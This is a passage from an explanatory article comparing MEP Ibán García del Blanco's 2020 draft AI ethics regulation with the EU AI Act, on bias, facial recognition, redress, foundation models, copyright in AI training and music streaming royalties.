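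The AI Act avoids the problem by regulating how companies handle data. Under Article 10, the data for training and testing a high-risk system must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The provider must look for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate measures against them. An inspector can check whether the provider did this work. However, a provider could do it all conscientiously and still sell a program that disadvantages women, and a rejected applicant would then have to rely on equal-treatment law.

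To test for ethnic bias, a firm needs to know people's ethnicity, which data protection law generally forbids it to process. Parliament's draft made no exception for such tests. The AI Act has allowed firms to use this data for them under strict conditions from the start. The July 2026 amendments widened the permission, as Orrick notes, and moved it to a new Article 4a.

### Social and environmental duties

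Articles 10 and 11 go furthest beyond product safety. The table separates the binding requirements these articles would have placed on high-risk technologies from what members only asked for in the resolution.

| Subject | Binding in the 2020 draft regulation | Only in the resolution | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections and disinformation | No interference in elections; no contribution to spreading disinformation | Transparent algorithms on video and streaming platforms | Systems meant to sway voters are high-risk; deepfakes need a label |
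| Work | Respect for workers' rights | Written notice to applicants and staff; retraining; a share of productivity gains | Employers must inform staff and their representatives before using high-risk systems at work |
| Gender | No widening of the gender gap by preventing equal opportunities | Diverse teams of developers | No separate duty beyond the rules on bias |
| Intellectual property | Respect for these rights and their exceptions | Safeguards for trade secrets when authorities inspect technology | Copyright duties for makers of general-purpose models |
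| Environment | An assessment by the authority, with measures to reduce damage | A study of AI's carbon footprint | Energy figures for general-purpose models; voluntary codes for other systems |

Even if binding, these duties would not have been easy to enforce. Every high-risk technology would have had to meet all of them, including a duty to promote "quality education and digital literacy". It is hard to imagine how a program that controls a factory's emissions would do that, or what an inspector would look for. The ban on spreading disinformation was clear enough in principle, but social media is not among the high-risk sectors, so the ban would not have covered the recommendation algorithms that matter most.

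The environmental duty is more concrete. The authority would have examined a technology's use of energy and natural resources, its waste and its carbon footprint, and ensured that measures were in place to reduce the damage. Members were more cautious in the resolution, where they wrote only that such an evaluation "could" take place "where relevant and appropriate". The article ties the measures to existing environmental law and commitments and sets no limits of its own. An authority could therefore have documented that the ranking program wasted electricity and still lacked clear grounds to refuse the certificate.

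Most of this became voluntary again in the AI Act. Parliament had wanted to turn the 2019 expert guidelines into law, and social and environmental well-being is one of their seven principles. *Recital 27* of the Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, still describes all seven as "non-binding".

### Facial recognition in public places

Under Article 12, only public authorities could have used remote biometric identification in public areas, and only for "substantial public interest purposes". They would have had to disclose the use and keep it proportionate, targeted and limited to specific objectives, places and times. Police could have scanned a crowd live or searched old recordings without a judge's prior permission. In a recital, members asked for judicial review and democratic scrutiny of the criteria, and they described the public interest more narrowly, as the security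 of individuals and national emergencies. They expressly excluded the protection of property, so a search for a car thief would not have qualified.

Private companies could not have used the technology in public areas at all. A supermarket that compared customers' faces with a list of known shoplifters would have broken the rule, assuming the rule applied to it.

The ban in Article 12 may not have covered the supermarket's facial recognition system. The article is in the chapter on high-risk technologies, and Article 6 limits that chapter to those technologies. Retail is not a listed sector and facial recognition is not a listed use, so the system would not have been high-risk. Police systems might have qualified through the sector "defence and security" and the entry on public decisions that affect people's rights. A court could have tried to apply the ban to the supermarket anyway, because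 Article 12, unlike the articles around it, doesn't contain the words "high-risk". Still, Article 6 is explicit, and the supermarket's lawyers would have had the better argument. The supermarket would still have been subject to data protection law, which already forbids most such uses without explicit consent.

The AI Act has almost the reverse emphasis. Since February 2025 it has banned police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions. SAIG's *Artikel 5 verboden AI praktijken* lists these as targeted searches for missing people and victims of serious crimes, preventing a specific threat to life or a terrorist attack, and searching for people suspected of offences with a maximum sentence of at least four years. National law must allow the use, and a court or independent authority must normally approve it in advance. Parliament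 voted in 2023 for a ban without these exceptions.

The Act classes police searches of recorded footage as high-risk instead of prohibiting them, and does the same for private remote identification where other law allows it. For these systems, it adds a form of oversight that Parliament's 2020 framework did not include. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anybody acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration and border authorities if it would be disproportionate, even though these are the authorities most likely to arrest or turn away the wrong person.

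The legal basis also differs. Parliament's draft relied only on the internal market. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the AI Act's limits on police use of biometrics also rely on Article 16 of the treaty, which concerns data protection. Without Article 16, a government could have objected that how its police search for suspects has little to do with trade.

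### Redress

Article 13 would have given people and companies the right to seek redress for harm that a high-risk technology caused in breach of EU law and the draft regulation's obligations. It does not specify a court, a deadline or who bears the burden of proof, and the amounts depended on Voss's liability report. In the resolution, members asked for affordable procedures, an impartial human review of every claim and funding for consumer organisations that help people bring claims. An applicant who suspected the ranking program could have sought redress from the firm or the chain, but the articles gave her no right to demand the reasons for her rejection, which she would have needed to win her case.

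Under Article 86 of the AI Act, a person significantly affected by a decision can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers nearly all the systems in Annex III. *EU AI Act Decoded Issue 15*, by the law firm Steptoe, notes an exemption for systems that serve as safety components in critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and the supply of water or electricity. The right will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

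BEUC, the European consumers' organisation, had lobbied for this right, and argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people cannot challenge an unfair decision if they don't know why a company took it. An article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, predicts that the right will have a limited effect because it covers only high-risk systems and data protection law already contains a similar one. But the older right mainly concerns decisions that a machine takes alone. Article 86 also applies when a recruiter makes the final choice based on a ranking, which is how most companies would use such a program.

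The Act contains no right to compensation. Once the applicant has her explanation, she can complain to a market surveillance authority, but to get any money she has to sue under other laws, such as those on equal treatment.

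## García del Blanco's positions on the AI Act, generative AI and creators' rights

The Commission published its proposal for the AI Act on 21 April 2021, six months after Parliament voted on García del Blanco's resolution. In the explanatory memorandum, it noted that Parliament had attached a complete draft law, and wrote that its proposal "takes into account" the resolution, as von der Leyen had promised. It added that it had done so "in full respect of proportionality, subsidiarity and better law making principles", which gave it grounds for leaving out parts of Parliament's draft.

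The Commission also cited the resolution in the proposal itself. According to Recital 5, which became Recital 8 in the final Act, the law "ensures the protection of ethical principles, as specifically requested by the European Parliament". A footnote gives the resolution's date and title.

This acknowledgement doesn't prove that the resolution had much influence. Von der Leyen had promised legislation on AI in July 2019, before García del Blanco began drafting, and the Commission published its first outline of the options in July 2020, three months before the vote. The parts on which the two texts agree, such as human oversight, draw on the 2019 expert guidelines and the White Paper. The Commission did not adopt García del Blanco's most distinctive ideas, such as the certificate from a public authority. The resolution may have mattered more as a sign that a large majority in Parliament, including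 the centre-right, would vote for binding rules.

On the eve of the proposal, García del Blanco told Euronews that AI "must always have a human-centered perspective" and contrasted this with China's mass surveillance technology. He wanted AI to respect fundamental rights and its benefits to be "as social and as distributed as possible". The Commission could easily have endorsed these general aims.

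### His part in the AI Act

Brando Benifei, an Italian from García del Blanco's S&D group, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, led Parliament's work on the AI Act. García del Blanco was S&D's shadow rapporteur for the opinions of the Legal Affairs and Culture committees, so he followed both texts and negotiated on the group's behalf. Parltrack's *14 Shadow opinions of Ibán García del Blanco* lists similar work on earlier files, including an opinion on AI in education and culture.

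The Legal Affairs Committee had exclusive competence for four articles of the AI Act, on transparency, human oversight, additional transparency duties and codes of conduct, according to Estrella Durá, a fellow Spanish socialist in the European Parliament. Lead committees can usually ignore another committee's opinion, but Parliament's rules required them to accept Legal Affairs' amendments on those subjects without a vote. Durá writes that García del Blanco represented Legal Affairs in the negotiations with the governments, and that the committee's work covered copyright, trade secrets, AI literacy and ethical principles. She is his party colleague, and Axel Voss, who drafted the committee's opinion, presumably had at least as much say as he did.

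Parltrack attributes 260 amendments on the AI Act to García del Blanco. He signed many of them with colleagues, so the total is a poor measure of how much he wrote himself. The outcomes on the subjects he was responsible for are easier to trace.

*Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), the European Parliament's negotiating position, added an article with six general principles for all AI systems, from human oversight to social and environmental well-being. This was the closest members came to reviving the 2020 framework. The negotiators removed the article, leaving only the non-binding Recital 27.

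Members wanted companies to make sure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. This AI literacy requirement became Article 4 of the Act, which took effect in February 2025. The Culture committee wanted software that monitors students for cheating during exams to count as high-risk, and the final Annex III includes it.

### Facial recognition and the police

Parliament soon wanted stricter limits on facial recognition than those in García del Blanco's 2020 text. He spoke in the debate on AI in criminal law on 4 October 2021, according to Parltrack's *71 Plenary speeches of Ibán García del Blanco*. Two days later, members called for a moratorium on police use of facial recognition to identify people other than victims of crime.

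According to the European Parliament, its two lead committees voted 84 to 7 in May 2023 to adopt a draft position on the AI Act that included bans on biometric surveillance. The draft banned all real-time biometric identification in public places, but police could still search recorded footage in serious cases if a judge agreed.

Just before the plenary vote in June, the EPP tabled an amendment to let police use live facial recognition in a few situations, such as a search for a missing child or a terrorist attack. La Nación reported that the law's negotiators thought this broke an agreement not to add anything the groups hadn't discussed. Jeroen Lenaers of the EPP argued that members should also consider how AI could protect citizens. Benifei and Tudorache replied that searches of recorded footage were enough.

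They had a weaker case when minutes matter, because a recording may show where an abducted child was an hour ago, but the police need to know where she is now. However, a live system has to scan everyone who walks past to find her, and once a city has installed the cameras and software, it can use them to search for more people. The plenary rejected the amendment on 14 June 2023 and adopted Parliament's position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions.

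García del Blanco had spoken in the debate the day before. Santos Mayo interviewed him in *AI, Culture and Future of the European Union*, apparently later that year, and asked about Europe's digital challenges. García del Blanco said biometric recognition was a particular danger to privacy and to people's control over their own image, and he called for a preventive approach. He did not say whether this approach ruled out exceptions for the police.

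Governments insisted on exceptions, and Parliament accepted three in the December trilogue. These are close to what the EPP had proposed in June and to García del Blanco's own 2020 rule, but compared with his rule, the police may use the technology for fewer purposes and normally need permission first. Durá wrote that they would always need a judge's authorisation, but the final Act lets them start first in an emergency and apply within 24 hours.

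### Foundation models and the December deal

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Parliament was still working on its position on the AI Act and had to decide what to require of foundation models, the large models behind chatbots. The final Act calls them general-purpose AI models. In February 2023, García del Blanco discussed the law on the radio with the computer scientist Nuria Oliver. Her research institute, ELLIS Alicante, listed the interview as *A European AI law that defends the common good* (2023).

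In its June 2023 position, Parliament required developers of foundation models to assess and reduce risks to fundamental rights and to register the models in an EU database. Developers of generative models would also have to disclose that content came from AI, design the models not to produce illegal content, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. (La Nación reported instead that they would have to publish the data itself, a far heavier duty.) The lead rapporteurs negotiated most of this, so it is safer to attribute it to Parliament and García del Blanco's group than to him personally. He spoke on generative AI in plenary again that July.

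In November, France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. They feared the rules would hold back European companies such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Parliament's negotiators insisted on some binding rules. On 8 December, after 36 hours of talks by Durá's count, the two sides agreed to divide the models into two groups. All developers have to document their models and meet two copyright duties, with some relief for open-source models. Developers whose models pose "systemic risk" also have to test them for dangerous capabilities, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

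Spain held the presidency of the Council during these talks, so a government led by García del Blanco's own party negotiated for the member states while he sat on Parliament's side. Durá presents this as an advantage and credits both the Spanish presidency and García del Blanco with helping to reach the deal. The party connection may also have made it harder for Spanish socialists in Parliament to criticise the exceptions for the police.

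Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. García del Blanco spoke in the debate the day before. Casadomo (2024) reported that the text kept several bans Parliament had wanted, including bans on the indiscriminate collection of facial images from the internet and on emotion recognition at work.

### Training on protected works

To train a generative model, a company copies huge numbers of texts, pictures or recordings and adjusts the model until it can predict or reproduce their patterns. Copying a protected work normally requires permission. The EU's 2019 copyright directive makes two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital material to find patterns and other information. Universities, other research organisations and cultural heritage institutions can mine works for scientific research if they have lawful access to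 them, and authors can't object. Anyone else with lawful access, including a company, can also mine works unless the rights holder has opted out by expressly reserving the right, for example with a machine-readable notice on a website.

If a songwriter in León puts such a notice on her website, a company that respects it will skip her site. But the company's crawler checks websites and does not recognise songs, so it may well collect the same lyrics from a fan page that has no notice. A model trained before she posted the notice keeps whatever it learned from her work. If she never opts out, she receives no payment, because the exception does not provide for any.

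Under Article 53 of the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect opt-outs. According to a recital, this applies wherever they train the model, though it is uncertain how far EU copyright rules can apply to copying in California. Developers must also publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. The Commission's template requires them to name the largest datasets and the top 10% of the internet domains they collected from, by amount of content. The songwriter might find the fan page's domain on the list if it is a large one, but she won't be able to tell from the summary whether the company used her song.

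The Act therefore keeps the opt-out but makes it easier to enforce. Many creators' organisations instead want companies to have to ask permission first and pay. They argue that lawmakers did not have generative AI in mind in 2019, and that a machine that is trained on songs and can write new ones competes with the people who wrote the originals.

AI developers reply that a model learns patterns and does not store copies, and that nobody could negotiate with the owner of every page on the web. OpenAI told a UK House of Lords committee that it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials". Developers also object that detailed disclosure would reveal trade secrets and that strict rules would drive training out of Europe.

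Parts of this defence have weakened. In November 2025, a Munich court held that the mining exception does not cover song lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorised and could repeat. The case was brought by GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and songwriters. AI companies have also signed licences with news publishers and record labels, so they can pay for at least some material. But those deals are with owners of large catalogues, and a general duty to ask permission would still be very hard to meet for the millions of blogs, forum posts and photographs whose owners a company can't identify.

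The two copyright duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. The opt-out remains the law. In March 2026, Parliament adopted a resolution drafted by Voss that called for fuller disclosure of the works used in training and fair pay for their authors. The dispute continued that summer, when Parliament hosted a forum on 1 July about what AI developers owe creators. Aquí Europa's *Hacia un pacto europeo por la creación* (2026) is an interview on the subject with Maravillas Abadía of the EPP and Irene Lanzaco of the Spanish news media association AMI.

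### Music streaming and virtual worlds

García del Blanco's most direct work for creators was a report on cultural diversity and authors' conditions in the music streaming market. Parliament adopted it on 17 January 2024 by 532 votes to 61, with 33 abstentions. Streaming brought in about two thirds of the music industry's revenue worldwide, but members complained that most authors earned very little from it.

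Part of the reason is how services divide the money. Most pool subscription fees and divide them by each track's share of all streams. If somebody pays €10 a month and listens only to one Asturian folk singer, most of the €10 goes to the stars other subscribers play. Recording owners also take a much larger share than songwriters. Members wanted the industry to revise pre-digital royalty rates, and condemned schemes in which authors accept lower pay in return for more prominent placement.

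They also asked for an EU law requiring services to be open about their recommendation algorithms and to make European works easier to find. They wanted services to label music generated entirely by AI, and they called for action against deepfakes that imitate a singer's voice without consent. Because of the common pool, AI-generated music is a problem for authors even when it imitates nobody. If machine-made tracks reach 5% of all streams, everyone else shares the remaining 95% of the money.

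The streaming services disagree. Spotify says that it pays roughly two thirds of its music revenue to rights holders, and that labels and publishers then pay artists and songwriters under contracts it isn't party to. That is a fair answer to the complaint about low pay, since a law aimed only at the services would not change those contracts. It is less convincing on recommendations, which the services control. But the members' approach to recommendations had a problem too, because an algorithm that promotes European songs to people who have shown no interest in them may annoy those users.

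On the same day, Parliament voted on a report about virtual worlds that García del Blanco had written with Voss. He told Santos Mayo that it covered the legal status of users' avatars, property rights, and civil, company and commercial law. Intellectual property, for example, is difficult to handle in virtual worlds because a trademark is valid only in the countries where its owner has registered it, while a virtual shop selling a copied handbag can have customers everywhere.

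Neither report was a legislative-initiative resolution like the 2020 one, so the treaties did not require the Commission to give reasons if it proposed nothing. García del Blanco acknowledged to Santos Mayo that the streaming report was not legislative, but said there was still excitement about it.

### Advanced AI

García del Blanco said little about machines escaping human control in his 2020 explanatory statement. An amendment he tabled that year to the Culture committee's opinion on Séjourné's intellectual property report also suggests that he gave this risk little emphasis. The draft warned that AI might surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term. To judge from Parltrack's *11 Amendments of Ibán García del Blanco related to 2020/2015(INI)*, he replaced this with a milder warning that AI was constantly gaining the ability to perform tasks typical of humans. He still wanted safeguards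 that would let people control and verify its decisions.

In September 2023 he wrote about AI in broader terms, in a foreword to a report on managing AI risks in Spain by ORCG (2023), a group that studies global catastrophic risks. He expected AI to change society and civilisation as well as individual lives, and warned of the consequences of misuse and weak democratic control. As a remedy, he proposed educating the public about AI so that people would know the risks at first hand. The foreword suggests that he took large-scale risks seriously, but he did not mention loss of control over AI or call for limits on how capable models may become.

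### After Parliament

By June 2025 García del Blanco was a partner at Lasker, a Madrid consultancy, according to the programme of a conference at the law firm Garrigues (2025), where he spoke on the history of the AI Act. A month earlier he discussed the balance between innovation and regulation, bias, intellectual property and what businesses need to know about the law on The AI Coffee Podcast's *The AI Act* (2025).

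Lasker, where García del Blanco is a partner, advises clients on their relations with public institutions. Its entry in the Spanish competition authority's register of interest groups, CNMC's *Lasker*, lists services such as following legislation, mapping who has influence, arranging meetings and running institutional campaigns. He therefore has a professional interest in regulation, and because he helped negotiate the AI Act, companies affected by it are obvious potential clients for the firm. The entry doesn't mention AI, but it covers only subjects within the authority's remit, such as telecommunications, energy and audiovisual media. It doesn't name Lasker's clients or show that he has lobbied on the AI Act.

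On 29 June 2026, the Council approved amendments that postponed the Act's high-risk duties, according to Aquí Europa's *La UE aprueba definitivamente el paquete de simplificación de la normativa* (2026). García del Blanco had no vote on them, and his opinion of them is unclear.
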